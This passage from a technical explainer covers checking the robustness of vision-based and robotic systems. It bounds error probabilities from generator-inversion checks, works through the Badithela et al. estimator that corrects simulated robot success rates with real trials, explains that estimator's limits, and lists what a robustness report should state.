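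A team could replace part of the assumption with a measurement. Suppose an inversion check on independent frames shows that at most 0.03% of them lie more than ε from anything the generator draws. A drive of 200 frames then includes such a frame with a probability of at most 200 × 0.03% = 6%. Subtracting this from the 92% above leaves 86%, a weaker claim, but one with evidence behind it. (The two 95% confidence levels together give at least 90%.)

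A larger ε or wider latents would make the assumption more plausible but the proof harder. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes this as a mismatch of goals, since designers choose latents to produce varied images, while a proof needs a small set of images.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, accept that a simulator is wrong and use a few real trials to correct it. They run the robot's policy in many simulated settings and repeat a random sample of those settings on the real robot. Their estimate is

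average success in simulation + average of (real result − simulated result) over the repeated trials.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 80% of simulated trials. In the 60 settings that the team repeated with real trials, it succeeded in 78% of the simulations and 70% of the real trials. The simulator overestimated success by eight points in those settings, so the corrected overall estimate is 72%. A confidence interval around this estimate stays valid however inaccurate the simulator is, because simulator errors make the real and simulated results differ more, which widens the interval.

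They tested this with a robot arm that picks up objects, using 60 repeated trials. The benefit depended on how well the simulated results tracked the real ones:

| Policy and test | Correlation with real results | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

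The interval in the first row shrank from 0.187 to 0.16, a useful but modest gain. Adding simulations eventually stops helping because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 60 real trials.

The method estimates average success, so it doesn't replace a worst-case search. If 1% of settings make the robot drop whatever it holds, 60 random trials will include none of those settings 55% of the time. The interval for average success can still be correct when this happens.

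The guarantee also assumes that the real and simulated settings are drawn independently from the distribution of settings encountered in use. Badithela and colleagues couldn't fully meet this condition. They used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, to represent the real world, and took the additional simulated objects from a separate collection of over 2,100 object models. They removed models with no counterpart among the real objects, but that doesn't make the two collections samples from the same distribution.

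### What to report

A reader can judge a robustness result only if the tester states where the search looked and how the tester checked that region against real data. A report should give at least:

- the search set, including the generator, its training data, any guidance or truncation, and any pixel changes added afterwards
- the latent limits, meaning the permitted range of each number in the code, the largest change from the starting code, and the number of steps and restarts
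- the held-out data, including where and when people collected them, how many independent drives or sites they come from, and how they differ from the conditions of use
- the distance, including the features it uses, the threshold for a match, and the error of the same inversion on the generator's own images

Akinwande and colleagues already report much of this, but not the distance from each held-out image to the closest one anywhere in the latent range.

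For the driving system, the statement could be that the search kept every number in the code between −2 and 2, and that inversion missed four of 10,000 photographs, each from a different drive over a full year. The missing share at the chosen distance is then below about 0.09% with 95% confidence. The report should also show those four photographs and describe what the driving system did with each.
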